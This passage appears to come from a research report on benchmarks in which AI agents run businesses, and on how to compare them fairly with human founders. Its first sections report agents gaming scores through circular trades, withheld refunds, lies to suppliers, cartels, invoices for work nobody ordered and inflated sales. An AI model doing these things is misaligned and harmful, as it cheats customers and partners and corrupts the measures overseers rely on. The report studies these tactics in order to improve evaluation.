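Taking big risks can raise an agent's rank when only its best run counts, as in CEO-Bench. Suppose one strategy always finishes with $1.2 million, while another has a 20 percent chance of finishing with $5 million and otherwise goes bankrupt. The risky strategy has a lower average, $1 million, but its best result in three runs averages $2.44 million. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked second among the models even though two of its three runs ended in bankruptcy. Nothing suggests that it was gambling on purpose, but a developer who wanted a high rank would have reason to choose a model that takes big risks.

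An agent can also score well by holding on to its money when most trading loses money. GPT-6.2 Astra won Make Me a Million-Bench this way, without making a sale. Whether this counts as gaming depends on the purpose of the test. Refusing to spend on a hopeless idea is good judgment, but if an idle account would win a ranking of business builders, the ranking doesn't measure what most readers expect.

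Simulations usually discourage doing nothing by charging fixed costs. A CoffeeBench roaster that only waits loses $2,806 in 90 days. Business Arena also charges daily costs, which hurt cautious models such as Qwen 3.7 Max. That model made purchases worth only 22 percent of its starting money.

### Which scores are easiest to game

| Way to raise the score | Revenue | Profit | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
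| Invoicing for work nobody ordered | If unpaid invoices count | If unpaid invoices count | Only if someone pays |
| Refusing refunds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lying to suppliers about rival offers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paying people to buy | Yes | No | No |
| Circular trades on credit | Yes | Yes, unless stock is revalued | No |
| Borrowing, or paying bills late | No | No | Yes |
| Doing nothing | No | If trading loses money | If trading loses money |

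Of revenue, cash and profit, revenue is the easiest to inflate, because an agent can raise it by selling at a loss. Cash is harder to fake, but it includes loans and investments, which is how HustleGPT's balance rose without a sale. Profit corrects for both problems but depends on estimates, such as what unsold stock is worth. None of the three shows whether the agent refused a refund it owed, so changing the score can't replace checking how the agent behaved.

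### How much did the instructions cause?

Some of this conduct followed naturally from the prompts. Andon Labs tells agents in Vending-Bench 2 that it will judge them "solely on your bank account balance". In the runs that compared GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.7, the prompt also included an instruction to do whatever it takes. Agents in the arena could send complaints to a management address, but they always got the same noncommittal reply, and management never intervened.

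Critics argue that a competent person would bluff and bargain hard in the same game, and that a model told to maximize profit in a simulation is following instructions. Claude World reports that Opus 4.6 seemed to know it was in a simulation, which is partly why Andon Labs was not particularly worried about its behavior.

The criticism that prompts cause the misconduct is strongest for CoffeeBench, where the prompt included an extreme target, a threat to the agent and a statement that no other measure mattered. The misconduct did not occur without that prompt. But prompts can't explain why models behaved differently under the same instructions. Sonnet 5.5 refused the circular trades that Kimi K3.1 Pro accepted, and GPT-5.5 paid the refunds that Opus 4.7 withheld.

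The argument is weaker for Bottleneck Labs' second trial. Its prompt was a single sentence, "Make as much money as you can, starting now," with no threat, and the people who received the invoices were real.

A good record in one test is also limited evidence about another. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Astra never lied in Vending-Bench 2, yet it proposed invented sales on the first day of CoffeeBench. It was open with its trading partner, so this was not the kind of lie that Andon Labs counts, but the sales would have made the accounts misleading.

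### Do people do the same?

Human founders and managers also inflate their numbers. Charlie Javice sold Frank, a company that helped students apply for financial aid, to JPMorgan Chase for $175 million after claiming more than four million users. Frank had about 300,000. A jury convicted her of fraud in 2025.

Such cases don't show how common fraud is, because most of it stays hidden. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates the hidden part. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to hire new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for old problems. If those clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, the extra fraud found among them shows how much usually goes unnoticed.

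The researchers concluded that only about a third of corporate fraud is normally detected. They estimated that 10 percent of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with an error range of 7 to 14 percent.

This can't be compared directly with CoffeeBench's 8 runs out of 12. Most managers aren't simultaneously given a target higher than any competitor has reached, threatened with immediate replacement and told that costs don't matter. A large company also has lawyers, auditors and employees who might object, while a CoffeeBench agent needed only one willing partner.

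Managers under pressure often use legal methods that harm the business. In a 2005 survey of more than 400 financial executives by John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal, 80 percent said they would cut spending on research, advertising or maintenance to meet an earnings target.

Online sellers, whose work is closer to what the agents do, have run schemes similar to Saul's campaign. Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio studied roughly 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups (*The Market for Fake Reviews*, 2022). Typically, the reviewer bought the product and left a five-star review, and the seller then refunded the money. The purchase counted as a sale, and ratings rose for a while.

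The human baseline also includes people who broke rules. Statistics on sellers' revenue include sellers who bought reviews, and many small businesses hide income from the tax authorities. Novak points out that Uber grew by ignoring taxi licensing laws and calls Airbnb an illegal hotel business. Because founders' results are heavy-tailed, excluding one company like Uber could greatly change the human average. A comparison that excludes rule-breaking agents but keeps rule-breaking founders would favor the founders.

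Misconduct is also much easier to find in agents than in people. Testers can read every email an agent sends and usually its reasoning, while investigators discover only a fraction of human fraud. Comparing counts of known offenses would therefore make people look more honest than they are.

### Does good conduct cost money?

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 but earned less. When training Opus 4.8, Anthropic had left out a part of Opus 4.7's training that covered business skills and resistance to hostile agents, after finding that it contributed to dishonesty.

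Opus 4.8 probably earned less mainly because it bought and stocked poorly, rather than because it was honest. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a worthless "membership". It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high and often left its machine mostly empty. The training it lacked had taught useful skills along with bad habits, so the comparison can't show how much honesty alone reduces earnings.

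Other results are mixed. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, and it averaged $9,235 in single-machine runs, compared with $11,182 for Opus 5, which did form cartels. But single-machine runs have no rivals to collude with, Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers, and with so few runs the gap could easily be luck. GPT-6 Astra, which never lied, has the highest score at $15,515, and GPT-6 Sol, which did lie, came second.

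### Countermeasures and what they cost

Testers could wait to calculate profit until customers can no longer get their money back. Customers can usually dispute a card payment for about 120 days, so the final score for a three-day trial would take about four months. The delay would let testers subtract refunds to people who paid one of Qwen's invoices by mistake, but the score would still not reflect spam or lies to suppliers.

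An audit would catch more, and the threat of one can work too. Sugiura and colleagues repeated the revenue test with Astra running both roasters and added one sentence to the prompt. In one version it was a warning that an outside auditor would review all transactions, and in another it was a statement that recording sales without economic substance was fraud.

| Prompt | Runs with inflated trades | Average revenue | Average profit |
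|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue target only | 3 of 3 | $34,514 | $187 |
| With audit warning | 0 of 3 | $17,252 | −$2,065 |
| With ban on fraud | 0 of 3 | $17,394 | −$3,896 |

Revenue halved, but genuine sales probably rose. If about $30,000 of the original revenue came from the circular trade, as in the run the researchers describe, only about $4,500 came from genuine sales. Because the target rewarded revenue alone, the agents switched to selling coffee below cost, which was honest but lost money.

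Warning agents about an audit costs nothing, but the warning might stop working if models learn that the audits never happen. Auditing a business with $1,000 could cost more than the business owns. Testers could save money by auditing a random sample, or by checking only that customers are real and unconnected to the agent.

A benchmark needs to penalize agents that break legal or conduct rules. Business Arena fines agents for trading without permits, at an average of about $2,280 per violation. The fines cost its weakest model, MiniMax M2.5, $51,750 per run, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came first despite averaging $2,900 in fines. An agent scored only on money does better by breaking a rule whenever that earns more than the fine.

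Voiding the whole run removes that option but throws away data. Bottleneck Labs would have lost two of its seven runs, and Opus 5 would have had no valid arena games. Strict limits can also make an agent too cautious, as Astra was with Andon Labs' delivery rule. Someone has to decide when bargaining becomes lying and apply the same standard to human players.

Testers can keep every run in the results if they report harms alongside earnings. Andon Labs did this for its real vending machines in 2025, monitoring misbehavior such as deception and scamming customers separately from the agents' job performance. A results table could list refunds owed and refused, unsolicited messages, false statements and laws broken. Most of the work is reading the records, since a single simulated year in Vending-Bench 2 produces 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Readers of the table would have to decide whether an agent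 that earned $11,000 and formed cartels did better than one that earned $9,000 and refused to.

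## What would a fair human comparison look like?

Most published advice on comparing AI models with people was written for exam-like tests, but much of it also applies to running a business. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that the usual methods were neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support claims that a model beats people. Common faults were small samples of whoever was available, different conditions for people and models, and results with no margin of error.

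Many benchmark reports lack basic details about human baselines. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated how much time the participants had.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI abilities, argues that readers can't fully interpret a claim about a professional task without an adequate human comparison. After a year of watching an agent run the vending shop in Anthropic's office, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026), "I don't actually think humans can do much better." That may be true, but Project Vend never had a person run the same shop.

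### Which demands a business trial can meet

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI system. This is easy to do with games. In *M3-BENCH* (2026), 50 people played all 24 games in the benchmark with the same interface, payoffs and rules as the models.

In a business trial, testers can give people and agents the same instructions, money and deadline, and publish every result. But the two groups will face different problems, because each decision leads to different customers and different trouble. Starting both groups in the same week is the closest testers can get to giving them the same problems. Testers can also restart an agent with no memory of its last attempt, which they can't do with a person.

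Small differences in wording can affect a comparison between people and agents. In the traffic experiment *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), the agents' prompt included a request to anticipate how others would react, but the people's instructions did not. This could explain some of the difference in which road they chose.

Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, developers should state how many people took part in the human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had. Developers with no human baseline should explain why. A report on a business trial could include all of this in a page.

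*RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners about randomized trials involving AI. One solution it describes is to keep numbered versions of the test setup. Models' scores fell sharply between two versions of the CEO-Bench paper, which shows why this is needed.

### Who takes part

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. That suits a test of memory or reasoning, but most adults never start a business, so an agent that beats this sample at running a shop may still do worse than ordinary sellers.

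People who chose to start a business are a better comparison for an agent told to start one. Testers could advertise $1,000 grants for first-time online sellers and pick participants from the applicants by lottery, as Nigeria's YouWiN! competition did with larger grants.

Proven founders would set a higher standard, but perhaps not much higher, because most founders who succeed with one venture-backed company don't succeed with their next. The most successful founders are also unlikely to spend three months on a $1,000 web shop, so those who volunteered would be a poor sample of proven founders.

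Experts may also know too much about the test. Han and colleagues say the two finance professionals who played EnterpriseArena had more than 8 and more than 14 years of experience. They describe the two experts who checked the simulator's output the same way, so they may be the same people. The economy follows the same path in every run, with a downturn that bankrupts most models between months 40 and 60. The human players built up more than $150 million in cash before it. This could be good judgment, but anyone who had checked the simulator might have known the downturn was coming.

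The number of people per business matters too. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) finds that AI has mainly increased the number of solo founders, while the best results still come mostly from teams. An agent that can start other agents to help it should arguably be compared with a team. Testers who can afford to recruit several kinds of participants should report results for each kind separately, rather than averaging them into a single "human" score.

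### What people and agents stake

A founder can lose savings, income and reputation, while an agent loses the testers' money. Paying human participants for good results restores some of that pressure, but the payment formula has to be right. In the traffic experiment, participants got £4.50 plus a bonus of up to £2 that depended on their travel times.

Suppose testers give each person $1,000 to trade with, cover any loss and let them keep half of any profit. One option is a gamble with a 10 percent chance of turning the money into $6,000 and a 90 percent chance of losing it all. The gamble loses $400 on average, but the participant's expected bonus is $250, so a sensible participant would take it.

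If participants instead keep 20 percent of the final balance, the gamble is worth $120 to them and doing nothing is worth $200, so they have a reason to trade only when they expect to come out ahead. Neither formula recreates the fear of being unable to pay rent, which may make real founders work harder or give up sooner than people in a trial.

### What each side may use

Testers can easily give a person and an agent the same amount of money, but it is harder to give them the same contacts. A person might make the first few sales to friends, as real founders often do, though they will soon run out of friends to sell to. Testers could ask participants to mark these sales, then publish the results with and without them. They should do the same for an agent's sales to customers who came because they had read about the trial.

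Legal identity requirements and bot checks are harder to deal with. If testers leave these barriers in place, the trial measures what an agent can earn today. To measure the agent's business judgment, testers could hire a person to complete sign-ups that require a human, without giving advice. They could also bar the human participants from any site that blocks agents, but those participants would then not be working like ordinary founders.

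According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra filed 21 requests for human help in Make Me a Million-Bench, or about four per business. If each request had taken an assistant 15 minutes at $40 an hour, the help would have cost $42 per business and raised Astra's average loss from $89 to $131.

### Charging for labor and computing

Suppose a person works 130 hours over 90 days and makes $900 before paying themselves. An agent makes $300 in the same period, uses $600 of computing and needs 40 hours of supervision. In the table, the person's time is worth $20 an hour and the supervisor's is worth $40.

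| Costs included | Person | Agent | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The business's own costs only | +$900 | +$300 | Person |
| Plus the person's time | −$1,700 | +$300 | Agent |
| Plus computing, but not the person's time | +$900 | −$300 | Person |
| Plus the person's time and computing | −$1,700 | −$300 | Agent |
| Plus the person's time, computing and supervision | −$1,700 | −$1,900 | Person |

The side that comes out ahead changes with nearly every line, although the businesses themselves do not. The hourly rate matters as much as the list of costs. With the person's time and computing included, the two sides tie if that time is valued at $9.23 an hour. Someone who would otherwise have spent the evenings watching television might reasonably use a lower rate. An engineer who turned down paid work should use a much higher one.

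The computing bill could be far larger than $600. In Bottleneck Labs' second trial, each agent cost about $133 a day to run. At that rate, 90 days would cost about $12,000, and no plausible profit on $1,000 would cover it.

A charge for using tools can also be too small to affect the comparison. Han and colleagues deduct $5,000 from a player's score for each use of an information tool, because the work would take up staff time in a real company. The best model used tools about 2.2 times a month, so its deductions over the full 132 months total roughly $1.5 million. The gap between the model and the human players is $73 million.

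No single set of prices suits every reader, so testers should publish each venture's profit before labor costs, along with the hours worked, the computing bill and the hours of supervision. Readers can then apply their own prices.

### Should the human have AI help?

Some studies ban AI tools to measure what people can do unaided. *AwarenessBench* (2026) banned them for 36 people taking a test of up to five hours. A ban would be almost impossible to enforce for 90 days, and the baseline would reflect a way of working that fewer and fewer founders use.

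The best-known evidence on AI help for business owners comes from Kenya. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 small-business owners, mostly through Facebook ads. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had run the business for a year. Half of the owners, chosen at random, got a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp that answered each question with three to five suggestions.

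The other half of the owners got a standard business guide. Owners who receive help may report better results to please the researchers, so giving both groups something made the comparison fairer. The researchers surveyed the owners three times before the trial and four times in the two months after it began.

On average, the adviser had no clear effect. The estimated gain was 0.05 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.06 to 0.16. But the researchers had planned in advance to split the owners into two halves by their earlier performance. With the adviser, revenue and profit were nearly 10 percent lower among the weaker owners and about 15 percent higher among the stronger ones, although the margin of error for the stronger group just includes no effect. The difference between the halves is better supported than the gain among stronger owners.

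In 2024 the researchers thought the split arose because weaker owners had asked for help with harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, finds no such difference in the questions or the advice, and attributes the split to which suggestions the owners followed.

*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that weaker owners tended to follow generic advice, such as cutting prices or advertising more, which raised costs without bringing in enough customers. Stronger owners picked ideas that suited their business. One car-wash owner, for example, started selling cold sodas to waiting customers. An agent running a business alone has nobody to reject its generic ideas, and Saul cut its app's price to zero within a day.

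GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the size of these effects may have changed. *Mapping AI into Production*, a newer trial that the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard dates to March 2026, studied 515 high-growth startups. Rembrand Koning worked on both this trial and the Kenyan one. The researchers told some of the startups how other companies had reorganized their work around AI. Those startups found 44 percent more uses for AI than the rest, were 18 percent more likely to win paying customers and had 1.9 times the revenue. The gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above.

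*AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025) is a registration that appears to describe the same trial. Under its plan, all the founders would take the same accelerator program, but some would learn more than others about using AI. If it is the same trial, the difference in revenue came from knowing how to use AI rather than from having it. "A person with AI help" could therefore mean very different things in two trials.

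Both trials suggest that AI help makes founders' results more uneven. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), a set of field experiments in online retail, found little evidence that the effect differed between small and large sellers. This may be because the platform itself added AI to its service for shoppers, so sellers had less advice to sort through.

More evidence is coming from three trials. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) is a registered trial of an AI mentor for entrepreneurs in Kampala. *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* (2026), a trial in Tanzania, runs until the end of December. In *AI Agents and Entrepreneurial Performance*, Choi and Liu (2025) planned to give teams of founders either limited or unlimited access to agents. All three trials compare people with more AI help to people with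 less, so they can improve the human baseline but can't show how an agent would do alone.

The most useful baseline for most readers is a person who may use any AI tool and records how they use it. This use needs a limit, because if the person hands the whole business to an agent, the trial only compares agents with each other. Testers could require the person to make the main decisions, such as what to sell and when to stop.

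### Three ways to run the comparison

| | People and agents start together | Agents matched with business records | People and agents take over similar businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main strength | Same weeks, money and rules | Many real founders with their own money at stake | Past results show what each business was already earning |
| Rough cost | $690,000 for 60 ventures a side | $420,000 for 60 agent ventures | $540,000 to buy 60 small businesses, plus running costs |
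| Main bias | Paid participants may behave differently from founders | Records miss founders who gave up early | Businesses for sale are unusual, and the test leaves out founding |

Having people and agents start their businesses at the same time is the best way to test whether agents do it as well as people. Outside events, such as a holiday rush, then affect both groups, although the groups might compete for the same customers.

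Matching agents with records of human-run businesses is cheaper because testers pay only for the agents. They could ask a payments company for anonymized financial records of businesses that started in the same month with about the same amount of money and the same kind of product.

Leaving failed businesses out of the records can seriously distort the result. Suppose 100 people start web shops and 60 never make a sale, so only 40 appear in the payment records. An agent that does better than 12 of those 40 is at the 30th percentile in the records. It also does better than the 60 who sold nothing, which puts it at the 72nd percentile of everyone who tried. A company that registers businesses before their first sale would have better records for this purpose than one that only processes payments.

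A takeover trial suits claims about managing a business. Testers would buy similar small businesses and randomly assign each one to an agent or a person. ZenML describes a takeover at the Stockholm café, where GPT replaced Gemini, but it did not include this comparison.

A takeover trial also needs fewer businesses because testers can adjust for past profit. If profits before and after the handover have a correlation of 0.7, the trial needs 1 − 0.7² = 51 percent as many. Thirty businesses a side could then give about as much information as 60 new ones a side. The $540,000 in the table assumes that each business makes $300 a month and sells for two and a half years' profit, or $9,000. Testers could recover some of that money by selling the businesses afterwards.

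The handover can favor either the agent or the person. An agent can read years of emails and accounts in an hour, while a person can phone the previous owner and ask what the accounts leave out.

### A 90-day trial with $1,000 per venture

The following protocol tests whether an agent does better than first-time founders who are allowed to use AI. It needs 60 ventures on each side, enough to distinguish a success rate of 10 percent from one of 30 percent.

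The testers advertise for people who want to start an online business and choose 60 applicants by lottery. One model in one harness also starts 60 ventures. Five people and five agents begin each week for 12 weeks, so that one bad week can't decide the result. Every venture gets $1,000, a registered company, a payment account and access to the same assistant for identity checks.

Each side also gets $2,600 per venture for labor. For a person, that is 130 hours at $20 an hour, or about ten hours a week. The testers pay it in installments even if the person closes the business early, so that the pay gives no one a reason to keep a hopeless business open. Participants keep 20 percent of the final balance as well. For an agent, $2,600 buys just under 20 days of continuous work at Bottleneck Labs' rate, so it has to decide when to work and when to wait.

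Some people will take the money and hardly try. The testers should keep them in the results, as Andon Labs kept Astra's five businesses that sold nothing.

Before the first launch, the testers publish the rules, including:

- the exact instructions, the model and the harness;
- how they will value unsold stock, debts and remaining customers;
- which conduct rules apply to both sides and who will judge violations;
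- how they will treat people who drop out and agents that crash;
- which comparison is the main one, so that nobody can choose it after seeing the results.

For the main comparison, the testers could pair every agent venture with every human one and calculate the percentage of pairs in which the agent's venture made more money. If the two sides are equally good, this should be about 50 percent. With 60 ventures a side, the trial would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true figure of 65 percent. A single enormous success would have little effect on this percentage, although it could determine the result if the testers compared averages.

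The testers then publish all 120 results, not just the averages. With 60 ventures in a group, they can estimate the median fairly well and get a rough idea of the 90th percentile, which is around the sixth-best result. They can learn very little about rare successes, because a group of 60 has only a 45 percent chance of including even one top-1-percent result.

| Cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
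| Starting money, if all of it is lost | 120 × $1,000 | $120,000 |
| Participants' pay | 60 × $2,600 | $156,000 |
| Computing | 60 × $2,600 | $156,000 |
| Company registration and accounts | 120 × $250 | $30,000 |
| Human assistant | 120 × 6 hours × $40 | $28,800 |
| Audits | 120 × $300 | $36,000 |
| Research staff | 2 people × 10 months × $8,000 | $160,000 |
| Total | | $686,800 |

The prices are assumptions, but the starting money is less than a fifth of the total, so giving each venture somewhat more would not change the budget much, and labor affects it far more. Without a limit on computing, the agents' bill at Bottleneck Labs' rate would be $720,000 and the total about $1.25 million.

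Hiring proven founders at $150 an hour would raise total participant pay from $156,000 to $1.17 million. For comparison, *AwarenessBench* paid each participant $70 for up to five hours, or at least $14 an hour. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) paid people who had or were working toward a PhD £150 per task, plus bonuses for completing several.

Testing a second model at the same time would add about $263,000, because it could use the same human baseline. Testing a model released the following year would require at least some new human participants, since prices and customers would have changed.

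The last ventures would finish about five and a half months after the first launch. Waiting another 120 days for card disputes would delay the final accounts until about nine and a half months after that launch. The testers could publish results earlier if they clearly labeled them as provisional.

### Is profit after all costs enough?

An owner deciding whether to use an agent may not care how well people would have done. If the agent makes money after the costs of computing, supervision and refunds, the owner is better off. Measuring profit also avoids most of the choices in this section, such as which people to recruit and what their time is worth. Anyone can repeat the test without spending $156,000 on participants.

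Other critics object to pitting people against AI. Haupt and Brynjolfsson, in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, argue that researchers should more often test people and AI working on a task together, which would direct development toward helping people rather than replacing them. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, also oppose the field's focus on superhuman performance without human involvement. The Kenyan results support testing people and AI together, since the same adviser seems to have helped some owners and hurt others. A trial could add a group in which people and agents share the work.

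An agent's profit is enough for an owner to decide between running a business with the agent and not running it at all, but not to decide whether to hire a person instead. Suppose a vending shop makes $200 a month after all costs with an agent running it, and would make $600 after all costs, including wages, with a part-time manager. The agent is profitable, but the owner would make $400 a month more with the manager.

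Losses are even harder to interpret without a human baseline. An owner whose agent typically loses $150 in 90 days should probably stop using it, but the owner would need a human comparison to know whether the losses came from a poor agent or a poor market.
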